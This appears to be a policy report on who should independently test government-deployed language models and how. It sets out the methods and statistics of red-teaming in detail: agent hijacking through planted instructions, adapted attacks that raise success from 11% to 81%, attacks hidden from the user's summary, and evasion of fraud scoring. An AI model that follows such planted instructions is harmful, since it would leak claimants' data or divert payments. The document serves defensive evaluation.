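Germany has given private auditors criteria written for machine learning, which FedRAMP's assessors have lacked. Its Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) published them in 2021 as a voluntary catalogue for cloud-based AI services. A provider that follows the catalogue has to consider attacks specific to machine learning, test against them and record its countermeasures. An auditor checks this work and writes a report for customers. The catalogue predates the language models that most agencies now rent, so it does not include prompt injection.

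In South Korea, ministries normally have to ask an intelligence agency, the National Intelligence Service, to review the security of an IT project before they start it. A review this early can still change the design, whereas American assessors often arrive when the system is nearly finished. The service also verifies security products that public bodies buy. It publishes guidance on AI but not its reviews of individual systems, so outsiders can't judge how well it examines models.

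In 2025 Singapore's AI Verify Foundation, set up by the country's digital regulator, ran a pilot pairing 17 organisations that had deployed generative AI, most of them companies, with 16 specialist testers. The testers examined each finished application, and the foundation published the lessons. One was that testers often have to check the steps inside an application, because the final answer may not show where a fault began. The pilot covered reliability and safety as well as security, and did not license or certify anyone.

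### Whether an ordinary cyber assessor can do the job

Governments have many people who check ordinary software and very few who specialise in attacking models. If the first group could do the second group's work, most of the shortage would disappear. Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025), in *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, argue that cyber red teams can do this work once they add people with AI expertise. Several of these researchers work at Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, a federally funded centre with a long history in cybersecurity.

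Sinha and colleagues argue that a red team that tests only a model, or only the software around it, is not imitating a real attacker, who would target whichever is weaker. Cyber red teams also have decades of practice in agreeing rules with the organisation they attack, studying likely adversaries and reporting flaws to those who need to know. Teams that specialise in AI often lack these habits. Researchers once told OpenAI about a way to extract training data from its model, and OpenAI fixed the flaw, but Google later released models with the same weakness. Sinha and colleagues suggest that better coordination might have prevented this. They also note that cyber red teams have adapted to the internet, cloud services and connected devices, and so can probably adapt to models.

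A review of published work covered 69 papers on cyber red teams and 99 on AI red teams. None of the cyber papers described a team exploiting an AI component. All the AI papers did, but none reported scanning the surrounding system or exploiting its ordinary software. Many working teams never publish, so the papers are an imperfect guide to what teams do. Even so, the review suggests that neither cyber teams nor AI teams, as they were, could have tested the benefits assistant properly.

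People on the other side of this debate think that software and AI differ in kind. They want separate centres for reporting AI flaws and separate reward schemes for finding them. In their view, fitting AI red teaming into cybersecurity would impose the wrong structure on a fast-changing field. The best support for this view comes from other parts of the same paper, where Sinha and colleagues accept that models fail in ways people do not predict, that testers often can't tell why, and that many of the best-known flaws have no fix.

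Sinha and colleagues reply that even if the systems differ in kind, they have the same kinds of vulnerabilities. That seems too strong, given what they say about flaws without fixes. Their better point is that ordinary security has unfixable flaws too. Spectre, a family of weaknesses in modern processors, has no general fix, so security teams block known attacks, make new ones harder and add layers of defence. They can take a similar approach to a model that sometimes follows a planted instruction.

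The paper is about red teams, and many agency assessors are not red-teamers. An assessor who mostly reads policies and checks settings would have to learn to attack systems before learning to attack models. That person can still do valuable work on the benefits assistant, such as checking which databases it can reach and whether anyone reads its logs. Someone with a few weeks' training could also run a published set of attacks. Designing a new attack against the office's own defences is much harder, and an office needs a specialist to do this if it wants to know how its assistant would fare against a determined fraudster. A mixed team looks like the right answer, with the scarce specialists reserved for work the others can't do.

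### One central test and many local systems

If 102 federal uses run on a version of Copilot, testing the same underlying model separately for each one would waste money and probably be worse than one good central test. Central testers can also get unreleased models and permission to jailbreak them, which a benefits office would struggle to negotiate.

CAISI could not test every system on its $10 million budget. Spending all of it on the 1,818 uses that agencies had deployed or piloted would provide about $5,500 for each and leave nothing for CAISI's work on national security. Testing only the 445 high-impact uses would raise the figure to about $22,500 each, but would still take the entire budget.

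The benefits office changes the model that the central testers approved by adding its own instructions, files and permissions. Sinha and colleagues note that secure components can interact in ways that make a system vulnerable, and that good controls can make a secure system out of insecure parts. Passing or failing the central tests therefore doesn't settle whether the office's system is secure.

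Suppose the office's authorising official has four favourable reports. CAISI tested the model before release, partly with its safeguards off. A FedRAMP assessor found the supplier's cloud service well protected. GSA's team approved the model family under its own sets of standing instructions. The office's assessors confirmed that only authorised staff can log in to the assistant. All four reports could be accurate without showing what the assistant does when a letter tells it to send another claimant's address to the writer, because nobody has tested that. Each checker could reasonably say that this test was somebody else's job, since CAISI and GSA never saw the office's system and the other two were checking ordinary controls.

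The agreement between CAISI and GSA is the most promising American attempt to close this gap, because it aims to test models in real work and produce checklists for other agencies. It covers an assistant that staff use on USAi, but not one that the benefits office has connected to its own claims database, unless the office uses the checklists and does the testing itself. Approval by model family also needs care, because if the supplier replaces the model with a newer one from the same family, GSA's approval may still appear to apply even though the office's assistant behaves differently.

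The sensible division of work would be for central testers to find attacks and for each agency to try them on its finished system, with a specialist's help where a mistake could lose someone money or put them in danger. This would work only if central testers shared the attacks with agencies, and CAISI has been publishing less since June 2026.

| Checker | What it mainly checks | Access | Main skill | Are results public? |
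|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agency's own assessors | The agency's system, against a list of controls | The system, its logs and staff, but rarely a rented model's weights | Conventional security | Rarely |
| GSA's testing team | Model families for USAi | Models as a cloud customer receives them | Testing language models | GSA has not said |
| CAISI | Advanced models and the hijacking of agents | Unreleased models, some without safeguards | Measuring and attacking models | Some, but fewer since June 2026 |
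| UK AI Security Institute | Advanced models and their safeguards | Whatever developers agree to give | Measuring and attacking models | Some, partly through developers |
| NSA and CISA | Defence and intelligence systems (NSA), civilian networks (CISA) | Classified intelligence (NSA), agencies' networks (CISA) | Knowledge of real attackers | Rarely for NSA; CISA shares some lessons without names |
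| Federally funded research centres | What the sponsoring agency asks for | Sensitive government and supplier data | Research and government experience | Methods often, findings rarely |
| FedRAMP assessors | The supplier's cloud service | The supplier's systems and documents | Conventional security | To agencies only |
| Specialist red-team firms | Whatever the client's contract covers | Set by the contract | Inventing attacks on models | Rarely |
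| Public competitions | Models in a setting the organisers build | Usually only what a user can type and see | Large numbers of varied attackers | Often |

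## What makes an evaluator independent

An evaluator is independent if the people who stand to gain or lose from a result cannot influence it. When an agency buys a model, these are usually the supplier, who wants the sale, and the officials who chose the model and want to start using it. The independent review that OMB requires for high-impact AI protects only against the officials' influence, and the reviewer may still report to the same managers as the system's developers.

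It is easier to check a claim of independence by breaking it into six questions:

- Who pays for the evaluation?
- Who appoints the evaluator, and decides whether to use it again?
- Who sets the test, including what counts as passing?
- Who controls access to the model?
- Who may publish the findings?
- Who can overrule them?

An evaluator can be independent in some ways and not in others. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six researchers from METR, a testing organisation that also works with CAISI, computers, office space and internal tools comparable to those of its own risk staff. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that employees may tell the METR team anything they would tell a colleague, except for customer data, legally privileged material and details of the models' architecture. Anthropic can't block what METR publishes, but it can require redactions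 in narrow categories set in advance. METR may say publicly whether it thinks those redactions were justified. METR also raised about $71 million in funding commitments in the six months to August 2026, so it has little need for fees from the companies it examines. But Anthropic chose METR and has no obligation to continue the arrangement.

Someone must always be able to decide against an evaluator's advice. In a federal agency, the authorising official can do so by accepting the residual risk. The evaluator loses its independence when someone with a stake in the result can change or withhold its findings before that official sees them.

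### Suppliers and the auditors they hire

Suppliers do most of the testing of their own models. According to the Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, an internal team usually assesses first what a model can do, and then whether the company's safeguards are adequate. Developers may bring in outsiders, choosing the timing and depth they think will be most informative. The internal team has better access than any outsider and often knows the model best, but the company controls all six parts of the process. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which grades AI companies, found that their safety frameworks sometimes lacked genuinely independent audits and did not make clear who had the authority to decide.

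Six AI companies have promised to use outside auditors. On 29 September 2026, the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta and Nvidia, OpenAI's president and Elon Musk of xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company agreed to put internal controls on its most advanced models, have an internal team check the controls, have an external auditor or evaluator assess whether they work, and have an independent board committee receive the reports. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, the accord creates no new legal requirement, and Trump called it morally binding.

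The companies agreed to hire their auditors by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027, CNA reports in *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). An auditor could therefore start work a month before there are any standards to audit against. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

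The accord names no government-appointed auditor and no common way of testing, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, so the companies will pick the auditors and work out the standards among themselves. The auditors report to the board, and none of the four layers of control includes a report to the agencies that use the models.

Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the signing of the accord but did not sign it, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Many agencies use models through those two companies' products and clouds. An office that uses Copilot may benefit from an audit of the underlying model, but the accord does not commit Microsoft to an audit of what it has built around that model.

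The first contracts with outside evaluators vary a good deal. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire in November 2026 and said the agreements supported its commitments under the accord. Apollo will place six people inside OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but it can't request a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish information it learned only from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it, though Apollo may say that OpenAI declined to do so. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, welcomes the choice of evaluators but objects that these terms fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September.

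Anthropic's arrangement with the consultancy Accenture offers less financial independence. Anthropic will pay Accenture directly, and the two companies already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that nobody with other significant business with a developer should evaluate it. Anthropic's own conditions require evaluators to be financially and operationally independent of the company they evaluate, and Accenture does not seem to meet them. Accenture also sells AI systems to public bodies, including DWP's letter-sorting tools, so it benefits when agencies trust AI.

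The accord's auditors will probably improve on self-assessment, especially where they can publish their findings. But the controls they will audit cover a model's capabilities, its alignment (whether it does what its developer intends) and whether it breaks into other systems. An auditor could approve all of these controls without checking whether a claimant's letter can mislead the benefits office's model.

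### Government testers and Executive Order 14409

Government testers don't depend on suppliers for money, but they may depend on them for access, as CAISI does under its voluntary agreements. CAISI also answers to political superiors. Edwards (2026) reports in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* that CAISI renegotiated earlier agreements to fit directives from the Commerce Secretary. A month later, officials told it to stop publishing assessments. CAISI is therefore fairly independent of the companies but much less independent of an administration that wants agencies to adopt AI quickly.

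Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, gives a central role to the NSA, an intelligence agency within the Pentagon. Section 3 of the order (*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, Federal Register, 2026) gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days to develop a classified benchmark to score models on "advanced cyber capabilities". A model that scores above a certain threshold becomes a "covered frontier model", a designation the NSA director makes after consulting other officials.

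The three bodies also had to design a voluntary framework under which a developer can ask whether a model it is building counts as covered. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The developer and the government choose those partners together. An earlier version of the order allowed 90 days, according to Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026).

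The benchmark measures how well a model can attack other systems, not how well it resists attack. Another part of the order directs officials to help federal agencies, states, rural hospitals and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate. An agency could therefore receive a model because it is unusually good at breaking into computer systems, even though no one has tested whether a document from an outsider can take control of the model.

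Section 3 also cannot be read as authorising a compulsory licence, permit or clearance before release. But this restriction applies only to that section, and the government has other powers. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities. A developer aware of this may not feel free to refuse a voluntary test. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls the result a "de facto" licensing system. That seems plausible for the largest developers, but it is hard to confirm because the framework is secret.

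The White House finalised the framework in August but had not released it by 10 September, according to CBS News (2026). It was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner listed what outsiders did not know, including which models it covers, who may read it and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. Such a restriction could shut out Britain's AI Security Institute.

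The test itself should be kept secret because a hostile government could use public questions to learn which attacks American officials can detect, and developers could train their models to do well or badly on them. Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, accepts the point about adversaries but objects to how much else is secret. The order does not require an unclassified summary for Congress and gives GAO no role. Smaller companies and researchers can't find out where the threshold is or whether the NSA applies it consistently. Even some of a developer's own staff may not learn their model's results if they lack security clearances. The need to protect the test doesn't justify all of this secrecy, since an unclassified summary could give the number of models tested and the number designated without revealing the questions.

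The table below rates four arrangements on how well each keeps control away from people with a stake in the result.

| | Supplier tests itself | Supplier hires an auditor | Government institute with voluntary access | Intelligence agency testing in secret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | Poor: the supplier | Poor: usually the supplier | Good: the government | Good: the government |
| Who appoints | Poor: the supplier | Poor: the supplier | Good: the government | Good: the government |
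| Who sets the test | Poor: the supplier | Mixed: the two negotiate | Good: mainly the institute | Mixed: the agency and others, unseen by outsiders |
| Who controls access | Poor: the supplier | Poor: the supplier, though some grant a lot | Poor: the supplier can decline | Poor: formally, the supplier can decline |
| Who may publish | Poor: the supplier | Mixed: depends on the contract | Mixed: the institute, if officials allow it | Poor: the results are classified |
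| Who can overrule | Poor: the supplier's managers | Mixed: managers can ignore a finding but not always edit it | Mixed: senior officials | Poor: the agency's head decides, and outsiders can't check |

Adding up the ratings would be misleading, because a low rating on one part can make the others irrelevant. An institute with public money and excellent tests cannot test a model that a supplier withholds. Publishing everything wouldn't solve the problem either. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) argues that AI gets less rigorous outside scrutiny than company accounts or food, but that many details are legitimately confidential and need experts to interpret them. It therefore recommends auditors with deep, secure access. That access also makes the evaluator a target for attackers. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026, including the theft of a key for using public models, though it believes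 the attackers reached nothing sensitive.

### Whether one body should set and apply the standard

In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), published that October, Mingyan Liu argues that the order gives the NSA director too many jobs. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The director both sets the standard for a covered model and decides which models meet it.
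2. With both jobs in the same hands, no outsider with the right expertise is in a position to catch mistakes.
3. This makes the framework less credible, and its decisions matter because they determine which models developers are asked to hand over.
4. Federally funded research centres that work for the Pentagon have the expertise and take no money from developers.
5. These centres already have contracts, staff and secure buildings, so adding them would cost a manageable amount of time and money.
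6. The Pentagon should therefore appoint them as assessors, leaving the final decision to federal agencies.

The order's text only partly supports step 1. It tells the Treasury, the NSA and CISA to design the benchmark jointly and to consult others, including NIST. The director's own power comes from one sentence: "Such a determination shall be made by the Director of NSA". Hickok takes this to mean the decision about each model. But the previous sentence is about determining the threshold, so a literal reader could conclude that the director sets the threshold. If the director both sets the threshold and designates models, Liu is right about the most important part of the standard, even though other agencies help write the test. If the director only designates models, the order already separates the two jobs to some extent.

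Liu states step 2 too strongly. The director must consult the head of CISA, which has its own technical staff, along with the National Cyber Director and the president's science adviser. They could spot a mistake, but the director only has to consult them, and they all serve the same administration. The order lists NIST among those to consult on the benchmark, but not on the determination. So the process includes some expertise from outside the NSA but none from outside the executive branch.

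Designing a test and running it don't always need to be separate jobs. CAISI does both, as most researchers do, which lets its testers change an attack as soon as they see that it isn't working. Other researchers can find errors in the methods CAISI publishes, but they can't check a classified benchmark this way, so Liu's case for a second assessor is stronger for a classified benchmark than for an open test.

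### Research centres as assessors

Liu names four possible assessors: MITRE's National Security Engineering Center, MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, and the Center for Communications and Computing at the Institute for Defense Analyses. Their independence from AI developers is an advantage over auditors whom those developers pay.

Their independence from the Pentagon is much weaker. Gallo (2026), in *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)*, explains that such centres depend on federal support. After a review, a sponsor can renew a centre's contract for up to five years at a time. At the Pentagon, the main sponsor must also approve all of a centre's work before it goes on contract. The NSA is part of the Pentagon and sponsors the Institute for Defense Analyses centre. Under Liu's proposal, a centre would check an official whose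 department decides whether to renew the centre's contract.

Procurement rules require the centres to be objective and free of organisational conflicts of interest. In 2019 GAO found that the conflict-of-interest policies of five Pentagon centres followed the rules, but those were studies and analysis centres, a different type from the four that Liu names. Such rules work best against commercial conflicts. They can stop a centre from owning shares in an AI company but can do little about a manager who would rather not contradict a sponsor.

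Time is a bigger problem than Liu acknowledges. Congress limits the staff-years that the Pentagon's centres may spend on Pentagon work each year, and in 2018 defence officials told GAO that demand far exceeded the limit. New assessments would have to displace other work or wait, but the government has at most 30 days with a covered model. A contract approved in advance would help but would not create more staff.

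The Treasury or CISA could partly avoid both problems by commissioning the assessments. According to Gallo, the limit doesn't apply to work that the centres do for other agencies, and the centre would then have a client other than the department it was checking. The Pentagon would still have to approve the work.

Another option is a centre with a civilian sponsor. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda* proposes one under the Commerce Department. Every year since 1993, Congress has barred the Pentagon from creating new centres, but that bar doesn't apply to Commerce. The laboratory would not depend on defence money, but it would both evaluate models and help American companies remain the world's trusted suppliers of AI. The second task would give it a reason to judge American models leniently.

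None of these centres would solve the secrecy problem. A second assessor with clearances could tell the NSA that its threshold was wrong, and a written disagreement would be harder to ignore than a remark in a meeting. But the assessment would remain classified, so a benefits office would learn no more than before. Liu also proposes that NIST publish the criteria for becoming a trusted partner, which would do more for openness because a hospital or utility could at least see why it had or hadn't qualified.

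Liu compares her plan to FedRAMP, GSA's programme for assessing cloud services. Both separate assessing from deciding, but they differ in who pays the assessor. As Maynard (2026) explains in *FedRAMP Issues Final Proposed Changes To Cloud Authorization Process*, the supplier hires and pays the assessor in FedRAMP, which creates the financial tie that Liu wants to avoid. This tie is tolerable in FedRAMP partly because the supplier has no say over the controls, which come from a public catalogue. An agency might notice if an assessor passed a weak service, but far fewer people could notice if the benchmark were classified.

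### Independent testing before an agency buys

MITRE's *AI Red Teaming* (July 2024), a memo for the next president, made a proposal that would be more useful to the benefits office. It would require independent parties to red-team high-risk AI systems before executive agencies acquire them. The testing would continue while the agencies adopted and ran the systems, and the government would publish the reports where appropriate.

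MITRE would probably benefit from such a rule, since more compulsory testing would mean more work for the federal research centres it runs. The memo points out that MITRE has no shareholders, may not lobby and does not compete with industry. That removes the profit motive, but a non-profit can still want to grow. However, MITRE also recommended using private experts, and its argument doesn't depend on who does the testing.

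The best part of the proposal is that testing happens before a purchase, when an agency can still refuse to buy or demand a change. Doing either is much harder after the award, as FEMA found. MITRE also wanted the tests to cover the whole system, including the people who use it. OMB's M-25-21, issued nine months later, does not require its independent reviewer to do any adversarial testing.

The memo expressly leaves out funding. The cost would be high but not prohibitive. If two specialists spent four weeks on each of the 445 high-impact uses, the total would be 3,560 person-weeks, or about 75 people working for a year. It may be harder to find that many people who can design new attacks than to fund their work.

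The memo also doesn't define "independent", and an agency could exploit this. The benefits office could hire a firm it liked, choose the attacks itself and withhold the report. A better rule would have the agency's inspector general choose the firm and let the firm design its own attacks on the finished assistant, including its standing instructions and database permissions. The firm would send its report unedited to the authorising official, and could publish a summary after the office had had time to fix the problems. The office would still pay the firm, but this would matter much less if the office could neither choose the firm nor change the report.

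## How specialists test a model's security

Suppose the benefits office's inspector general has hired a specialist firm to attack the finished letter-reading assistant. The firm can't try every possible letter, and a few hundred good results don't show how the assistant would treat the next letter. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) says that comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components. Models can react to small changes in their input, people can't easily interpret their inner workings, and developers often change the system during testing. Specialists therefore search for attacks that succeed, and what they find depends on their skill, time and access.

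### Setting up the test

In *Test and Evaluation of Systems with Embedded Machine Learning Components*, Smith, Martinez and colleagues at Sandia National Laboratories, a US Department of Energy laboratory, adapt the usual red-team procedure to systems that contain machine learning. Their procedure has eight steps. The team agrees on the scope, recruits the right specialists, gathers information, finds the points where someone could influence the model, looks for weaknesses there, exploits them, works out how the damage affects the system's purpose, and writes a report. Testers who discover a gap late can return to any earlier step.

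To agree on the scope, the firm and its client first write down exactly what the firm will test. For the office, the list covers the version of the language model, the standing instructions, any filters, the files the assistant can search, the records it can change and the points at which a caseworker checks its work.

The firm also has to describe the attacker. A violent former partner who wants a claimant's address can post letters, probably knows her name and date of birth, and sees only what the office sends back. A fraudster who wants to divert payments may have his own claims and can watch what happens to them. A dismissed employee may know the standing instructions by heart. An assistant could resist the former partner but fail against the former employee, so a report that doesn't describe the attacker is hard to interpret.

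The firm then settles access and the rules of the test. It needs the supplier's permission and, ideally, a copy of the assistant connected to fictional claimants, so that a successful attack doesn't pay a stranger or reveal a real address. Testers who can read the assistant's standing instructions don't have to spend days guessing them, as an outsider would. They also need the logs, because the assistant may change a record even when its draft reply looks normal.

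Testers also have to decide which safeguards to leave on. In the hijacking tests for CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), the testers used American models with the safeguards that ordinary customers get. They ran GLM-5.2, a Chinese model with open weights, on their own servers without extra filters, as an organisation hosting it would. They also reproduced two of the developer's published scores to check that they had set the model up properly. This is a sensible precaution, since a badly configured agent may ignore a planted instruction only because it fails at every task.

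In August 2026, NIST published a draft four-stage method for building custom evaluations of AI systems, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026). The method can help agencies design their own tests, but it covers evaluation in general, so an agency would still have to supply the attacks for a security test.

### Known attacks

Testers usually begin with published attacks. These take little effort to run, and if one succeeds, the system has a weakness that anyone could exploit.

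NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, published in September 2025, compares three DeepSeek models with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4. Most of the 19 benchmarks measured performance. With a common jailbreak, the most secure DeepSeek model, R1-0528, answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, while the American models answered 8%. Agents built on R1-0528 were also, on average, 12 times as likely as those built on leading American models to follow planted instructions. In simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away login details.

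The jailbreak figures are more useful to a buyer than the ratio, because "twelve times as likely" could mean 12% against 1% or 60% against 5%, and an office would respond very differently to each. The announcement also had a political purpose, since Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used it to argue that relying on foreign AI is dangerous. But the gaps are too large to dismiss as political, and CAISI was more favorable about a Chinese model the following summer.

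CAISI tested GLM-5.2 in July 2026 with HijackEval, a private benchmark in which an agent works with invented emails, calendar entries and documents. The testers had 31 public attacks, four malicious tasks for the agent to carry out, and three places to plant the instructions. For each combination of task and place, they picked the best attack on one set of scenarios and measured it on another, because the winning attack's score would otherwise have been partly luck.

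None of the public attacks hijacked GLM-5.2. A tester who used only those attacks would have reported an attack success rate of 0%, meaning that the attacker achieved their aim in none of the scenarios.

### Attacks designed for the target

CAISI then used an automated system that searches for attacks suited to each model by trying one candidate after another. GLM-5.2 withstood more candidate attacks than the other open-weight models and fewer than the closed American ones. The testers concluded that GLM-5.2 was "probably" more robust than other open-weight models. The evidence does not support a much stronger conclusion, because they ran the search five times, on only one malicious task, with the instructions planted in one kind of place.

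The clearest measurement of what adaptation adds comes from CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, published in January 2025. The testers attacked agents running on Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which developers have long since superseded. They used AgentDojo, a public test from researchers at ETH Zurich that simulates four settings: an office workspace, travel booking, the messaging service Slack, and banking. In each scenario, the agent has a legitimate task from its user and encounters data containing instructions for a different, malicious task. The hijacking succeeds if the agent completes the malicious task.

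Claude 3.5 Sonnet was among the best models at resisting AgentDojo's existing attacks, the strongest of which succeeded only 11% of the time. Testers from CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then designed new attacks for this model. They developed the attacks on a random sample of the workspace tasks and tested them on workspace tasks they had held back. The strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time.

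The model had not changed between the two measurements, so the 11% reflected the age of the attacks as much as the strength of the model. Because the testers held tasks back, the increase can't be explained by attacks that only suited the tasks used to develop them. The new attacks also worked in the other three settings, so a real attacker might succeed against the benefits office without knowing much about how it arranges its files. The 81% can't be taken as the rate for a current model, but the increase from 11% is a good reason to distrust any test that relies on old attacks.

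CAISI's staff also found errors in the AgentDojo test's scenarios, and spent several days fixing them and extending the test. They added malicious tasks such as running a program from an untrusted site, sending out all of a user's files, and emailing tailored phishing messages to everyone the user was due to meet. They frequently got the agent to do each of these.

Inventing attacks by hand is slow, so companies now train models to do it. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes a test by the security company Gray Swan using its automated attacker, Shade. Gray Swan collected 85 recorded sessions of coding and personal-assistant agents, chose points where an outsider could plausibly plant text, and replayed the sessions from those points with attacks that Shade had written. Each attack had to succeed within a single agent turn.

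Gray Swan trained the automated attacker Shade against Claude models, so the report warns readers to be careful about comparing models. An attacker trained on one family of models may be weaker against others, which would make those others look safer. An office comparing two suppliers' scores should ask which models the attacker was trained on.

### The Gray Swan competition

Gray Swan has also tested agents through a public competition. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analyses the three-week contest, which offered $40,000 in prizes. In it, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to hijack agents running on 13 models. The UK AI Security Institute and several developers sponsored the competition, and CAISI helped with the analysis.

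The organisers wrote 41 scenarios. In 18 the agent used tools such as email or shopping systems, in 15 it worked on code, and in eight it operated a computer through the screen. Participants didn't know which model they were attacking, but they could see the conversation up to the point of attack and knew which harmful action they had to cause. In most scenarios, they also had to keep any sign of the attack out of the agent's reply to its user. In one, a user asked an assistant to look for urgent emails, and participants had to make it mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary. Like that user, a caseworker who sees only the benefits assistant's draft would see no sign of such an attack.

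Participants' attacks succeeded 8,648 times, including at least once against every model. The success rate ranged from 0.5% against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Attacks on Gemini succeeded in all 37 of the scenarios that counted towards the results, and attacks on Opus succeeded in 13.

More capable models weren't reliably safer. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, both scored around 85% on a test of graduate-level science questions, but attackers succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini and 4.8% against Kimi. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* concludes that such comparisons can help people choose between models. Attacks on Gemini also worked more often when it was operating a computer (16.2%) than when it was using tools (8.9%), so an office should look for results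 from a setting like its own.

The rates also depend on what the testers count. Participants could try an attack and look at the response before deciding whether to submit it to the judges. Dziemian and colleagues divide successes by all attempts, which gives 3.2% overall. Dividing by the 67,634 submissions would give 12.8%. Both figures are correct, but a supplier would look four times as safe if it reported successes per attempt rather than per submission.

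After the competition, the researchers reran 2,679 successful attacks on all 13 models and two others. Attacks transferred mostly from well-defended models to weaker ones. The 44 that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 worked between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the other models. None of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL 235B, one of the weaker models, worked on Opus. Attacks that defeat a well-defended model probably exploit a weakness that models share, whereas cruder methods also work on weak models.

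A test assembled from public material can overstate a model's security. The researchers published 95 attacks that had worked on Qwen but on none of the closed models in the study. They withheld the rest for safety, though the UK institute and CAISI received the full set. If the benefits office ran the 95 published attacks against one of those closed models, the model would get an excellent score because the researchers had chosen attacks that it resists.

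One skilled tester can also be more useful than a large group. A single participant wrote 63 nearly identical attacks that together worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. An agency hiring testers should therefore care more about their skill than their number.

Dziemian and colleagues warn against reading the rates as measures of security in real use. Their attackers knew more than most real ones would, which raises the rates. But they had only one exchange with the agent, while a real fraudster could write again after seeing the office's reply. Most of the models ran with extended reasoning turned off, and Kimi K2 resisted attacks somewhat better with it on.

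### Repeated attempts

In its hijacking study, CAISI also tried each of five malicious tasks 25 times, because a language model can respond differently to the same input. The average success rate rose from 57% with one attempt to 80% with 25.

If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

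The expression (1 − *p*)^*k* is the chance that every attempt fails. Suppose each hostile letter to the benefits office has a 2% chance of working. The chance that 100 letters all fail is 0.98^100, or about 13%, so the sender has about an 87% chance of succeeding at least once. The table gives the same calculation for three rates, including the lowest and highest from the competition.

| Chance per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts |
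|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 5% | 39% |
| 2% | 18% | 87% |
| 8.5% | 59% | Over 99.9% |

A stamp costs very little compared with a diverted benefit payment, so the office should look mainly at the right-hand column. A rate that seems reassuring for one letter may be unacceptable for a service that accepts thousands of letters a day from anyone.

However, the formula overestimates CAISI's own result. With *p* at 57%, at least one of 25 independent attempts would almost always succeed, but CAISI measured a success rate of 80%. This is probably because 57% is an average over very different cases. If the agent almost always fell for some attacks and almost never for others, repetition would add little, since most attacks that could work would have worked the first time. Testers should therefore calculate the effect of repetition separately for each malicious task or, better still, measure it.

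### Judging harm

The same 57% average covered attacks that differed greatly in what the attacker gained. CAISI's five malicious tasks ranged from sending a harmless email to a stranger to stealing a user's five largest files, deleting the originals and demanding a ransom. The file theft rarely worked, but CAISI argued that the affected office or company should still take it seriously. Getting a malicious script to run was easy, and it was very harmful because it could let the attacker do much else.

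Suppose that 60 of 100 test letters get the benefits assistant to file an urgent letter in the wrong place, and 2 of 100 get it to reveal another claimant's address. The attacks' average success rate is 31%. If the office then fixes the misfiling completely, the average drops to 1%, but the former partner is just as likely to find the address as before. The firm should report each result separately and say what it would mean for the person affected.

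For this purpose, Smith and colleagues recommend an impact analysis, in which testers follow a successful attack through the rest of the system. For example, testers can measure how well the caseworker's check works by giving caseworkers some of the compromised drafts and counting how many they stop.

Someone also has to decide what counts as a success. A program can check whether the assistant changed a record, but not so easily whether a summary is misleading. The competition's organisers used a program to check for harmful actions and a language model to score the agents' replies from 0 to 10, where a score above 7 counted as a pass. They chose this threshold from experience with earlier competitions and did not tune it on the new data. A firm that uses a model as a judge should have people read a sample of the model's verdicts.

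### Testing a predictive model

Planted instructions don't work on a fraud-scoring model, so testers mainly check whether a fraudster can get a false claim to score below the level at which staff investigate. They start with false claims the model catches and change only what a fraudster could change while still getting the money. If the model catches 90 of 100 false claims, and 50 of those 90 score below that level after the changes, the attack success rate is 50 out of 90, or 56%, which the original 90% detection rate doesn't measure.

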